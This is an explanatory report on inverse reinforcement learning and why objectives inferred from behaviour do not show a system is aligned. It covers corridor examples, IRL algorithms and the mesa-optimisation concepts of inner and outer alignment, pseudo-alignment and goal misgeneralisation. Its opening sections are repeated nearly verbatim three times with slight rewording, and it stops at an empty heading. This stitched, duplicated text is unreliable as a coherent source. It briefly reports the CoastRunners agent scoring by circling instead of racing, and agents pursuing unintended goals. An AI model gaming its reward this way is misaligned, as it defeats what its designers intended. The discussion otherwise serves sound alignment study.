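# Inverse reinforcement learning, revealed objectives, and why they do not show that a system is aligned

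## What a revealed objective is, and what alignment compares

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a family of methods for inferring an agent's goals from its behaviour. An observer starts with a record of behaviour and looks for a reward function that the agent appears to maximise. A reward function is a rule that assigns a number to each state, or to each step, of an agent's course through its environment. The person, animal or machine that the observer studies is called the demonstrator, and the inferred reward function is the demonstrator's revealed objective. IRL is attractive for AI safety because engineers cannot simply read a goal off the weights of a neural network, but anyone with access to the system can record its behaviour.

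Suppose a software agent starts at the left-hand end of a corridor with a coin at the right-hand end, and in every run it goes straight to the right-hand end. These runs would fit an agent that seeks the coin, the right-hand end itself, or the wall behind the coin. The corridor is a simplified version of CoinRun, a video game in which Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents with the coin always at the far right. The agents mostly ignored the coin when it was placed elsewhere.

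### Rewards, policies and the two directions of inference

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a number in return, and over many attempts shifts towards behaviour that collects a larger total. The usual mathematical setting is the Markov decision process. For a corridor of five cells, with the coin in cell 5, its parts are as follows.

- A state s is everything about the present situation that matters for what happens next. Here it is the agent's cell: s ∈ {1, 2, 3, 4, 5}.
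- An action a is a move open to the agent: a ∈ {left, right}.
- The dynamics p(s′ | s, a) give the probability of arriving in state s′ after action a in state s. Moving right from cell 2 leads to cell 3, so p(3 | 2, right) = 1.
- The reward function r(s, a, s′) gives a number for each step: 10 for the step into the coin's cell, 0 for any other.
- The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The agent's total, or return, is G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …
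- A policy π(a | s) gives the probability that the agent takes action a in state s. "Always go right" is the policy with π(right | s) = 1 in every cell.

"Markov" refers to the condition that the next state depends on the present state and action alone, however the agent got there.

The forward problem is to find the policy with the highest expected return, given all the other parts, including the reward. If γ = 0.9 and the run ends at the coin, an agent that goes straight from cell 1 reaches the coin on its fourth move, for a return of 0.9³ × 10 = 7.29. One wasted move at the start reduces this to 6.56. "Always go right" is therefore the optimal policy, and a competent learning algorithm should find it.

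In the inverse problem, the observer has the policy, or more often a set of trajectories (recorded sequences of states and actions), and must find a reward function that accounts for the behaviour. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, posed the task for "observed, optimal behavior" and named two uses for it. An engineer could pass on a skill by demonstration, and a scientist could find out what reward a natural system is optimising. They also recognised that many different reward functions make the same policy optimal. A recent review, *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), still describes the problem as ill-posed for this reason.

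The difficulty takes two forms in the corridor. First, different reward functions can have the same best policy. If the observer replaces the coin reward with a penalty of 1 for every move until the agent reaches cell 5, the reward changes on nearly every step, but going right is still the best policy. Second, "10 for the coin" and "10 for the right-hand end" are the same function on the five states above, because the coin is always in cell 5. They differ only in a larger set of situations where the coin can be somewhere else. A follow-up study of the game, *CoinRun* (2023), makes the same point about the training levels, on which "get the coin" and "go to the right" are equivalent rewards. More recordings from the same corridor would not help with either problem, but a run with the coin in cell 3 and the agent starting in cell 4 would help with the second, because an agent seeking the coin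 would have to go left.

### Four objectives

What this report's title calls a revealed objective appears in much of the safety literature as the "behavioral objective".

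## What a revealed objective is, and what alignment compares

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a family of methods for inferring an agent's goals from its behaviour. An observer starts with a record of behaviour and looks for a reward function that the agent appears to maximise. A reward function assigns a number to each state, or to each step, of an agent's course through its environment. The person, animal or machine being observed is called the demonstrator, and the inferred reward function is the demonstrator's revealed objective. IRL is attractive for AI safety because engineers cannot simply read a goal off the weights of a neural network, but anyone with access to the system can record its behaviour.

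Suppose a software agent starts at the left end of a corridor with a coin at the right end, and in run after run it goes straight there. It is presumably after the coin, but the same runs would also fit an agent that is trying to reach the right end, where the coin always lies, or the wall behind the coin. The corridor is a simplified version of the video game CoinRun. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on CoinRun with the coin always at the far right. When the coin was placed elsewhere, the agents mostly ignored it.

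### Rewards, policies and the two directions of inference

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a number, and over many attempts shifts towards behaviour that earns a larger total. The usual mathematical setting is the Markov decision process. Its parts, for a corridor of five cells with the coin in cell 5, are as follows.

- A state s is everything about the present situation that matters for what happens next. Here it is the agent's cell: s ∈ {1, 2, 3, 4, 5}.
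- An action a is a move open to the agent: a ∈ {left, right}.
- The dynamics p(s′ | s, a) give the probability of arriving in state s′ after action a in state s. Moving right from cell 2 always leads to cell 3, so p(3 | 2, right) = 1.
- The reward function r(s, a, s′) gives a number for each step: 10 for the step into the coin's cell, 0 for any other.
- The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The agent's total, or return, is G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …
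- A policy π(a | s) gives the probability that the agent takes action a in state s. "Always go right" is the policy with π(right | s) = 1 in every cell.

"Markov" refers to the condition that the next state depends on the present state and action alone, however the agent got there.

The forward problem is to find the policy with the highest expected return, given the reward and all the other parts. With γ = 0.9 and the run ending at the coin, an agent that goes straight from cell 1 reaches the coin on its fourth move and earns 0.9³ × 10 = 7.29. Wasting one move at the start reduces the return to 6.56. "Always go right" is therefore the optimal policy, and a competent learning algorithm should find it.

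In the inverse problem, the observer has the policy, or more often a set of trajectories (recorded sequences of states and actions), and must find a reward function that accounts for them. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, posed the task for "observed, optimal behavior" and named two uses for it. An engineer could pass on a skill by demonstration, and a scientist could find out what reward a natural system is optimising. They also recognised that many reward functions make the same policy optimal. A recent review, *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), still describes the problem as ill-posed for this reason.

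The corridor shows the difficulty in two forms. First, suppose the observer replaces the coin reward with a penalty of 1 for every move until the agent reaches cell 5. The new function gives a different number on every step, but going right is still the best policy. Second, "10 for the coin" and "10 for the right-hand end" are the same function on the five states above, because the coin is always in cell 5. They differ only in a larger set of situations where the coin can be somewhere else. A follow-up study of the game, *CoinRun* (2023), makes the same point about its training levels, on which "get the coin" and "go to the right" are equivalent rewards. A thousand more recordings from the same corridor would not resolve either ambiguity. A run with the coin in cell 3 and the agent starting in cell 4 would resolve the second, since an agent pursuing the coin would have to turn left.

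### Four objectives

Much of the safety literature calls the revealed objective the "behavioral objective". The term comes from *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019), which defines it informally as the objective that a system's behaviour appears to optimise, and then as "the objective recovered from perfect inverse reinforcement learning". The paper takes the idea of perfect IRL from *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018). Critics soon objected that "perfect" has no exact meaning here.

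Having a behavioural objective does little to distinguish one system from another. Arguably, as Hubinger and colleagues note, even a bottle cap has one, because the cap is always optimal under an objective that gives 1 to whatever it does and 0 to anything else. The cap keeps water in the bottle because its designer aimed for that, but the cap itself has no aim. Hubinger and colleagues reserve the word "optimizer" for a system that searches through possible outputs or plans for those that score well on an objective represented inside the system. They treat being an optimiser as a property of a system's internal structure and "not a property of its input-output behavior".

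## What a revealed objective is, and what alignment compares

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a family of methods for inferring an agent's goals from its behaviour. An observer starts with a record of that behaviour and looks for a reward function that the agent appears to maximise. A reward function assigns a number to each state the agent reaches or each step it takes. The person, animal or machine being observed is called the demonstrator, and the inferred reward function is the demonstrator's revealed objective. IRL is attractive for AI safety because engineers cannot simply read a goal off a neural network's weights, but anyone with access to the system can record its behaviour.

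A software agent starts at the left end of a corridor and, in run after run, goes straight to a coin at the right end. These runs fit an agent that seeks the coin, but they would also fit one that seeks the right end of the corridor or the wall behind the coin. The corridor is a simplified version of CoinRun, a video game in which Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents with the coin always at the far right. When the coin was elsewhere, the agents mostly ignored it.

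### Rewards, policies and the two directions of inference

In reinforcement learning, an agent acts, receives a number in return, and over many attempts shifts towards behaviour that collects a larger total. The usual mathematical setting is the Markov decision process. For a corridor of five cells, with the coin in cell 5, its parts are as follows.

- A state s is everything about the present situation that matters for what happens next. Here it is the agent's cell: s ∈ {1, 2, 3, 4, 5}.
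- An action a is a move open to the agent: a ∈ {left, right}.
- The dynamics p(s′ | s, a) give the probability of arriving in state s′ after action a in state s. Moving right from cell 2 always leads to cell 3, so p(3 | 2, right) = 1.
- The reward function r(s, a, s′) gives a number for each step: 10 for the step into the coin's cell, 0 for any other.
- The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The agent's total, or return, is G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …
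- A policy π(a | s) gives the probability that the agent takes action a in state s. "Always go right" is the policy with π(right | s) = 1 in every cell.

"Markov" refers to the condition that the next state depends on the present state and action alone, however the agent got there.

The forward problem is to find the policy with the highest expected return, given the reward and all the other parts. If γ = 0.9 and the run ends at the coin, an agent that goes straight there from cell 1 reaches it on the fourth move, for a return of 0.9³ × 10 = 7.29. Wasting one move at the start lowers the return to 6.56. "Always go right" is therefore the optimal policy, and a competent learning algorithm should find it.

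In the inverse problem, the observer has the policy, or more often a set of trajectories (recorded sequences of states and actions), and must infer a reward function that explains them. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, posed the task for "observed, optimal behavior" and suggested that engineers could use it to pass on a skill by demonstration, and scientists to find out what reward a natural system is optimising. They also pointed out that a large set of reward functions makes the same policy optimal. The review *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still describes the problem as ill-posed for this reason.

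The corridor shows this difficulty in two ways. If the observer replaces the coin reward with a penalty of 1 for every move until the agent reaches cell 5, the reward for every step changes, but going right is still the best policy. The rewards "10 for the coin" and "10 for the right-hand end" are the same function on the five states above, because the coin is always in cell 5. They differ only in a larger set of situations where the coin can be somewhere else. A follow-up study of the game, *CoinRun* (2023), likewise describes "get the coin" and "go to the right" as equivalent rewards on the game's training levels. A thousand more recordings from the same corridor would not resolve either ambiguity. A run with the coin in cell 3 and the agent starting in cell 4 would at least separate the coin from the right-hand end, since an agent after the coin would have to turn left.

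### Four objectives

Much of the safety literature calls the revealed objective the "behavioral objective". The term comes from *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019), which defines it informally as the objective that a system's behaviour appears to optimise, and then as "the objective recovered from perfect inverse reinforcement learning". The paper took the idea of perfect IRL from *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018). Critics soon objected that "perfect" has no exact meaning here.

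Having a behavioural objective does little to distinguish a system. Hubinger and colleagues point out that arguably even a bottle cap has one, because the cap is always optimal if it scores 1 for whatever it does and 0 for anything else. The cap keeps water in the bottle, but only its designer had that aim. They therefore reserve the word "optimizer" for a system that searches through possible outputs or plans for those that score well on an objective represented inside the system. This definition concerns the algorithm a system runs, so two systems could behave identically even though only one is an optimizer.

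With that, there are four objectives to keep apart.

| Objective | What it is | Term in Hubinger and colleagues | In the corridor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revealed | The reward function an observer infers from behaviour | Behavioural objective | The coin, the right-hand end, or any other reward that makes running right the best policy |
| Training | The reward or loss on which engineers trained the system | Base objective | 10 for reaching the coin, 0 otherwise |
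| Internal | A goal the system represents and uses when it chooses, if it has one | Mesa-objective | Unknown: perhaps the coin, perhaps the far wall, perhaps no goal at all, only a fixed tendency to move right |
| Intended | What the designers or users want the system to pursue | The programmers' intended goal | Collecting the coin, wherever it lies |

Usage varies between papers. Langosco and colleagues, for instance, use "intended objective" for the reward on which they trained their agents. This causes no problem in a game where the designers want exactly what they reward, but elsewhere the intended objective and the training objective often differ. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, describes an agent that engineers had trained to maximise its score in the racing game CoastRunners. It went round in circles, scoring heavily, and never finished the race.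 The agent did well on its training objective, but the engineers had chosen the wrong objective. Outer alignment is the problem of making the training objective match the intended one.

Inner alignment is the problem of making the internal objective match the training objective. Hubinger and colleagues illustrate it with an agent that learns to find doors in a maze, where all the doors in training happen to be red. During training, the goals "reach a door" and "reach something red" earn the same reward. In a maze with blue doors and some red objects, the agent may go to the doors or to the red objects, depending on which goal it acquired. The reward was right in either case. Their other illustration, offered only as an analogy, is evolution, which selects for genetic fitness yet produced people who decide not to have children. If a system has no internal objective, inner alignment in this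 sense does not apply to it, though the system may still behave badly.

Once training is over, the training reward no longer directly influences what the system does. If the system is an optimiser, it selects what to do according to its internal objective, so Hubinger and colleagues expect its behaviour to look like a coherent attempt to move the world in some direction. This expectation links the internal objective to the revealed one. Hubinger and colleagues add that it is unclear whether internal search is necessary or sufficient for such coherence.

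A mismatch between the training objective and the revealed one also does not prove that the system has acquired a rival goal. Leike and colleagues call this mismatch the reward-result gap and list more ordinary causes, such as rewards that are too rare, too little exploration, and training that stalls early. A corridor agent that has never learned to jump over a pit in cell 4 will stop in cell 3, and a naive observer may conclude that it prefers cell 3. Langosco and colleagues distinguish capability failure, where the agent no longer does anything sensible, from goal misgeneralisation, where it stays competent and appears to pursue a different goal.

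Some later definitions of alignment are based directly on the revealed objective. *Re-Define Intent Alignment?*, an online discussion of these concepts, defines an agent as "intent aligned" if the optimal policy for its behavioural objective would take no actions that people would judge bad, dangerous or catastrophic. This definition presupposes a single behavioural objective, so it makes alignment look easier to establish through IRL than it is. If "coin" and "right-hand end" both fit the record, their optimal policies differ as soon as the coin moves, and the agent may count as intent aligned under one objective but not the other.

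### Aligned with what

The claim that a system is aligned is incomplete until we specify what it is aligned with. Inner alignment is alignment with the training objective, so a system could be perfectly inner-aligned with a reward that nobody should have written. Outer alignment is alignment with the designers' intention, which may be foolish or malicious.

Gabriel considers several things a system could be aligned with: the instructions a person gives, the intentions behind them, the preferences their choices reveal, the preferences they would have if better informed, their interests, and values. He separates the technical question of how to get a system to follow given principles reliably from the normative question of which principles it should follow. Leike and colleagues address only the technical question. They aim for an agent that behaves as its user intends, and they expressly set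 aside whose preferences should count.

The distinction between "intended" and "desirable" also matters for definitions of misalignment. According to *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), these definitions all refer to goals or behaviours that are unintended *or* undesirable from a human point of view. A system that faithfully helps a fraudster does what its user intends, but its behaviour is still undesirable. The paper defines misalignment in terms of desirability and notes that this standard can be very strict. A system that placed slightly too much value on people drinking green tea would already count as misaligned. That flaw might not matter to anyone, so knowing only that a system is misaligned reveals little about how dangerous it is.

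IRL can be used on either side of this comparison, which often causes confusion. When the demonstrator is a person, the inferred reward is a candidate for what a machine should pursue. When the demonstrator is the machine, the inferred reward describes what the machine already appears to pursue. Discussing the use of IRL on people, Gabriel objects that nobody can work out what ought to be done just by studying what people do, since people can be mistaken. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) gives the example of clicking on a link, which may neither benefit the person nor reflect their values. Similarly, an inference about a machine can at best show what the machine pursues, which is only one of the two things that alignment compares.

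### Human feedback and distribution shift

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people judge a model's outputs, often by picking the better of two, and developers train a separate reward model to predict those judgements. The reward model then scores the outputs of the model being trained, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring outputs more likely. The training objective here is already an estimate of what people want, with its own errors. It is also seldom the only objective. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists RLHF alongside training on worked examples and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which suits tasks such as mathematics and programming where correctness matters. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, point out that the leading models typically go through several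 such stages, so a current chatbot's "training objective" is a sequence of objectives.

Distribution shift occurs when a system faces situations different from those in which people trained or observed it. It happens in the corridor when someone moves the coin, and in the maze when the doors turn blue. Hubinger and colleagues call a system "pseudo-aligned" if its internal objective agrees with the training objective on past training data but not robustly beyond it, and "robustly aligned" if the agreement holds across distributions. The two kinds of system may look exactly alike on the training data.

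Suppose an auditor has watched the corridor agent for a long time, applied the best IRL method available, and obtained "10 for the coin". The auditor now wants to certify the agent as aligned. Is this the only reward function that fits the record, or did the method choose it from several that do? What did the method assume about the agent's competence? Will the function still describe the agent after the coin has moved? Does it correspond to a goal that the agent represents and uses? Does it match what the designers intended, and is what they intended worth having? Which of these questions can the auditor answer by observing behaviour, and which need a further premise?

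## How inverse reinforcement learning works out a reward from behaviour

The auditor's recording of the corridor agent contains states and actions but no rewards. To infer a reward, an IRL method must add a behavioural model, which is an assumption about how a reward produces behaviour. It must also add a rule for choosing among the rewards that fit the recording, because there are always several.

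Russell posed the problem of inverse reinforcement learning in 1998, in *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)*. Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007), quote his list of what the observer has: measurements of the agent's behaviour over time "in a variety of circumstances", measurements of its sensory inputs, and a model of the environment.

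Researchers use IRL to imitate skilled demonstrators, study animals and elicit people's preferences. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) point out that the reward inferred for imitation need not be the demonstrator's own, provided that it helps the learner behave well, but a reward used to find out what an agent wants must represent its preferences faithfully. An auditor who wants to know what an AI system pursues has to meet this stricter requirement, though much of the early work aimed at imitation.

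### One run, four rewards

Readers can follow the methods by hand in a smaller corridor with four cells, numbered 0 to 3. In each cell the agent can go left, stay or go right. A move into a wall leaves it where it is. The agent collects the reward of its current cell at every step, the discount factor is 0.9, and the run never ends. The observer sees the agent go right until it reaches cell 3 and then stay there.

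The value V(s) of a cell is the total discounted reward the agent collects starting from that cell if it follows this policy. It equals the cell's own reward plus 0.9 times the value of the next cell. In cell 3 the agent collects R(3) for ever, so V(3) = R(3)/(1 − 0.9) = 10R(3), and working backwards from cell 3 gives the other values.

| Candidate | Reward in cells 0, 1, 2, 3 | Value of cells 0, 1, 2, 3 |
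|---|---|---|
| End only | 0, 0, 0, 1 | 7.29, 8.1, 9, 10 |
| End plus bonus | 0, 0.5, 0, 1 | 7.74, 8.6, 9, 10 |
| Staircase | 0, 1, 2, 3 | 24.39, 27.1, 29, 30 |
| All zero | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |

The agent collects the current cell's reward whatever it does next, so the best action is the one that leads to the neighbouring cell with the highest value. The observed policy is therefore optimal exactly when the values never fall from left to right. All four candidates meet this condition, the last because its values are all equal.

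The recording rules out some rewards. With a bonus of x in cell 1, the agent would collect 10x by staying there for ever and x + 8.1 by moving on to the end, so any bonus above 0.9 would have kept it in cell 1. But the recording is consistent with an agent that values only the end, one that also likes a cell on the way, one that likes each cell more than the last, and one that is indifferent to everything. The methods in this section each pick from the full set of rewards that fit the recording, which the next section covers.

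### Ng and Russell's linear programme

In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell assume that the demonstrator is optimal. In the basic version the observer knows the dynamics and the demonstrator's action in every state. The test for whether a reward fits is then

(P* − Pₐ)(I − γP*)⁻¹R ≥ 0 for every other action a.

R is the list of rewards, I is the identity matrix, P* holds the transition probabilities under the observed policy, and Pₐ holds those under action a. The expression (I − γP*)⁻¹R is the list of values, so the test compares the value of where the demonstrator goes with the value of where action a would have taken it. The inequality is linear in R, so standard linear-programming software can search the rewards that satisfy it.

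A reward of zero everywhere is consistent with any behaviour, so Ng and Russell add a rule for choosing among the rewards that fit. For each state, they calculate how much more total reward the demonstrator's action is expected to bring than the best alternative. They then choose the reward function that maximises the sum of these margins minus a penalty. The penalty is λ times the sum of the absolute rewards, which favours reward functions that are zero in most states. They also limit the size of each reward so that the margins can't grow without limit.

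In the corridor the margins are V(1) − V(0), V(2) − V(1), V(3) − V(2), and zero in cell 3, where pushing against the wall has the same effect as staying. They add up to V(3) − V(0). If no reward may exceed 1 in size, the staircase has to shrink to (0, ⅓, ⅔, 1). The total margin is then 2.71 for end only, 2.26 for end plus bonus, 1.87 for the staircase and 0 for all zero. With λ = 1 the penalties are 1, 1.5, 2 and 0, which leaves scores of 1.71, 0.76, −0.13 and 0, so end only has the highest score.

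This sensible-looking answer depends on λ, even though the behaviour is the same in every case. In terms of the rewards, the total margin is 2.71R(3) − 0.81R(2) − 0.9R(1) − R(0). If λ lies between 1 and 2.71, the best of all permitted rewards is (0, 0, 0, 1). Below 0.81, the programme returns (−1, −1, −1, 1), the reward of an agent that dislikes every cell but the last. Above 2.71, the penalty on any nonzero reward exceeds what it adds to the margin, so the answer is all zeros.

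Zhu, Zhang and Boedecker (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Convex Optimization*, derive this upper threshold for the general case and suggest setting λ just below it to get the simplest nonzero reward. They tested the programme on a 16 × 16 grid, giving it the complete optimal policy. The recovered reward had a cosine similarity of 0.85 with the true reward (1 would mean the same pattern, and a random reward would score about 0), and its optimal policy matched the true optimal policy in 94% of the cells. This is a good result, but the test met all of the method's assumptions, including that the demonstrator is flawless.

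An animal that runs to one reward and then to another may take opposite actions in the same place, and Zhu and colleagues warn that the programme will then tend to return all zeros. They solve this by cutting the recording into stretches and fitting a reward to each, which requires the observer to know where one subgoal ends and the next begins. *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a taxonomy of such optimisation problems, gives a softer version in which the demonstrator's action should beat each alternative by one unit, but any shortfall is penalised rather than forbidden. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) keeps the whole set of feasible rewards and shows how it shrinks as recordings from several imperfect demonstrators are added.

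### Abbeel and Ng's feature matching

In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng (2004) found that a learner could perform as well as its teacher without knowing the teacher's reward. They assumed that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, R(s) = w · φ(s). For driving, the features φ might record whether the car has just collided or is in the middle lane, and the weights w express how much each feature matters. They also assumed that the teacher tries to maximise this reward, though it need not succeed.

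The total that a policy earns then depends on the policy only through its feature expectations,

μ(π) = E[φ(s₀) + γφ(s₁) + γ²φ(s₂) + …],

the discounted amount of each feature that the policy meets. Its expected return is w · μ(π). If a learner's feature expectations lie within a distance ε of the demonstrator's, and the length of w is at most 1, their returns differ by at most ε. This holds for every such w, which is why the learner never has to find the right one.

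The algorithm starts from a random policy and then repeats a cycle:

1. Find the weights, of length at most 1, under which the demonstrator beats every policy found so far by the widest margin.
2. If that margin is at most ε, stop.
3. Otherwise compute the best policy for those weights, add it to the collection, and go back to step 1.

In the corridor, each cell has one feature, which equals 1 when the agent is there. Starting from cell 0, the demonstrator's feature expectations are (1, 0.9, 0.81, 7.29). If the random first policy is to stay in cell 0 forever, its feature expectations are (10, 0, 0, 0). The weight vector that best separates the two policies points in the direction of the demonstrator's expectations minus the first policy's, and is about (−0.77, 0.08, 0.07, 0.63). The best policy for these weights is to go right and stay at the end, as the demonstrator does, so no margin remains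 at the next check and the algorithm stops.

If the first policy had been to walk to cell 1 and stay there, the weights would have been about (0, −0.74, 0.07, 0.67), and the algorithm would have stopped just as soon. The earlier weights treat cell 0 as the worst place in the corridor, whereas these treat cell 1 as the worst. The difference comes from the random choice of starting policy, which has nothing to do with the demonstrator. The learner behaves correctly either way, but an auditor who took the weights to be the demonstrator's aims could reach different conclusions from different runs.

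Abbeel and Ng are clear about this: their algorithm "does not necessarily recover the underlying reward function correctly". What they prove concerns performance. With k features, the algorithm needs at most on the order of k/((1 − γ)²ε²) rounds, up to a logarithmic factor. To come within ε of the demonstrator with probability 1 − δ, it is enough to record

m ≥ 2k/(ε(1 − γ))² × log(2k/δ)

runs. For four features, a discount factor of 0.9, an ε of 1 (returns can reach 10 here) and a 5% risk of failure, that is about 4,060 runs. The bound covers the worst case, and in a corridor without chance one run would do.

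The inferred reward depends on which features the observer lists. If the true reward differs slightly from the closest weighted sum of those features, the learner's performance falls in proportion to the largest difference. If the observer lists positions but leaves out the coin, no choice of weights can represent a preference for the coin.

### Bayesian IRL

Instead of returning one reward, Ramachandran and Amir give every reward a probability. They start from a prior, a distribution over rewards that reflects what the observer believed beforehand, and update it on the recorded actions. The demonstrator may make mistakes, but costly ones are rarer. The probability of action a in state s is

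P(a | s, R) ∝ exp(αQ*(s, a, R)),

where Q*(s, a, R) is the return from taking a and behaving optimally afterwards. The parameter α stands for the observer's confidence in the demonstrator. At α = 0 the actions are random, and as α grows the model approaches perfect optimality. Bayes' rule then multiplies the probability of the recording under each reward by that reward's prior probability.

This model separates the four candidates because it also includes how bad the alternatives would have been. The table below uses a single run of four steps (right, right, right, stay) with α = 1 and assumes that the four candidates are the only possibilities. The third column gives the result if the observer considers them equally likely beforehand. The last column gives the result if the observer expects small rewards, so that the prior probability falls by a factor of e (about 2.72) for each unit of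 total absolute reward.

| Candidate | Probability of the run | Result with equal prior | Result with small-reward prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| End only | 0.080 | 23% | 52% |
| End plus bonus | 0.063 | 18% | 25% |
| Staircase | 0.200 | 56% | 1% |
| All zero | 0.012 | 3% | 22% |

The staircase does well under the equal prior mainly because its numbers are larger. When rewards are larger, a mistake loses more reward, so the model gives a run without mistakes a higher probability. If the staircase is scaled down to a maximum of 1, it gives the run a probability of only 0.049, which is lower than "end only" gives it. Multiplying the reward by three has the same effect on this model as multiplying α by three, so a demonstrator with strong preferences looks exactly like a more careful one with mild preferences. A later section covers the case where the observer does not know how rational the demonstrator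 is.

Ramachandran and Amir prove that when the demonstrator is optimal and the observer knows the complete policy, the linear programme's answer is the single most probable reward under a Laplacian prior, which favours small rewards. The penalty λ in the older method is thus a belief that most states have no reward. For planning problems with a few goals and many states with no reward, they suggest a prior with peaks at the high and low ends. For an adventure game in which an agent hunts treasure, they used a prior that links the rewards of similar states.

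"Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning" recommends using the mean of the distribution over rewards as the estimate, because a distribution with several peaks has no single representative peak. The best policy for the mean reward also minimises the learner's expected loss. The mean is less helpful for interpretation. If half the probability lies on "the coin" and half on "the right-hand end", the mean reward values both at half strength, which neither hypothesis does.

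In simulated environments of 10 to 1,000 states, the method came closer to the true reward than the linear programme when the demonstrators were a half-trained learner and a planner with a short horizon. However, it needed a lot of computation, because checking a new reward can mean solving the forward problem again. In *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Bajgar, Abate and colleagues (2024) reduced the computation by sampling Q-values and calculating the reward from them, which is far less work than calculating Q-values from a reward.

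### Maximum entropy IRL

Matching features leaves a gap that Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, set out to close. Many different mixtures of behaviour can have the same average features, and Abbeel and Ng had no principle for choosing one. Ziebart and colleagues choose the probability distribution over whole paths that matches the demonstrator's features and is otherwise as spread out as possible, which is to say that it has the greatest entropy. When actions have certain outcomes, that distribution gives a path ζ the probability

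P(ζ) = exp(R(ζ))/Z,

where R(ζ) is the total reward along the path and Z is the sum of exp(R) over all paths, so that the probabilities add up to 1. Paths with equal rewards are equally likely, and each extra unit of reward makes a path e times as likely.

The formula turns frequencies into strengths of preference. Suppose that a driver takes route A on 80 days out of 100 and route B on 20. Then

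P(A)/P(B) = exp(R(A) − R(B)) = 80/20 = 4,

and so R(A) − R(B) = log 4 ≈ 1.39. Someone who assumed a perfectly optimal driver would have to conclude that the gap is zero, because an optimal driver uses both routes only if they are equally good. The figure of 1.39 also takes the driver's rationality to be 1. With a rationality of β, the exponent becomes β(R(A) − R(B)), and at β = 2 the same hundred days imply a gap of 0.69.

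To fit the reward, the software compares the feature counts that the model predicts with those in the recordings. It raises the weights of features that the demonstrator meets more often than predicted, lowers the others, and repeats until the counts agree. The small corridor has 13 possible paths of three moves from cell 0. Without discounting, the path straight to the end has a probability of 0.18 under end only, 0.14 under end plus bonus, 0.55 under the staircase and 0.08 under all zero. The bonus lowers the probability because an agent that spends all three steps in cell 1 also collects 1.5, as much as one that goes straight to the end. No finite reward fits this demonstrator perfectly, because it always takes the straight path. A reward of 5 in cell 3 already raises the probability to 0.93, and a larger one raises it further, so in practice the fit needs a penalty on large rewards to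 make it stop.

Ziebart and colleagues use a small road map to show how the path formula differs from the Bayesian model. Three equally good routes lead from A to B. One branches off at the start, and the other two share their first stretch. A model that assigns probabilities one action at a time splits them evenly at each junction, giving the first route 50% and the other two 25% each. The maximum entropy model gives each route a third. The two models would therefore infer different rewards from the same traffic counts.

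Ziebart and colleagues tried the method on GPS records from 25 taxi drivers in and around Pittsburgh, covering over 100,000 miles in 12 weeks. The road network had more than 300,000 segments, and 22 features described road types, speeds, lanes and turns. Given each trip's start and end, the model predicted the route.

| Model | Share of route distance predicted | Trips at least 90% predicted |
|---|---|---|
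| Fastest route | 72.4% | 43.1% |
| Maximum margin | 75.3% | 46.6% |
| Action by action | 77.3% | 50.4% |
| Maximum entropy | 78.8% | 53.0% |

The improvement over the other models was statistically significant, but predicting the fastest route scored only about six and a half percentage points lower on distance. The test measured how well the models predicted routes, and no one had an independent record of what the drivers cared about to compare with the learned costs.

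The 2008 formula is only an approximation when actions have uncertain outcomes. Suppose that one option pays 1 for certain and another pays 0 or 2 with equal chances. The approximation averages exp(reward) over the outcomes, so it predicts that the demonstrator takes the gamble about 61% of the time, although the average payment is the same. It treats good luck partly as if the agent had chosen it. Two years later Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey, in *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, developed a version for settings in which information arrives step by step. Cevher (2020), in *Theory and Methods for Reinforcement Learning*, sets out the resulting policy:

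- π(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a) − V(s))
- V(s) = log Σₐ exp Q(s, a)
- Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γE[V(s′)]

V and Q are "soft" values, which account for noise in the agent's future choices too. The agent can respond to chance outcomes but cannot assume good luck when it plans, and the probability of choosing the gamble is now 50%. An 80/20 choice between two actions still means a gap of log 4, but between their Q-values, which combine the immediate reward with everything that follows. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe this as the most popular formulation of IRL.

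### Neural rewards and rewards written as code

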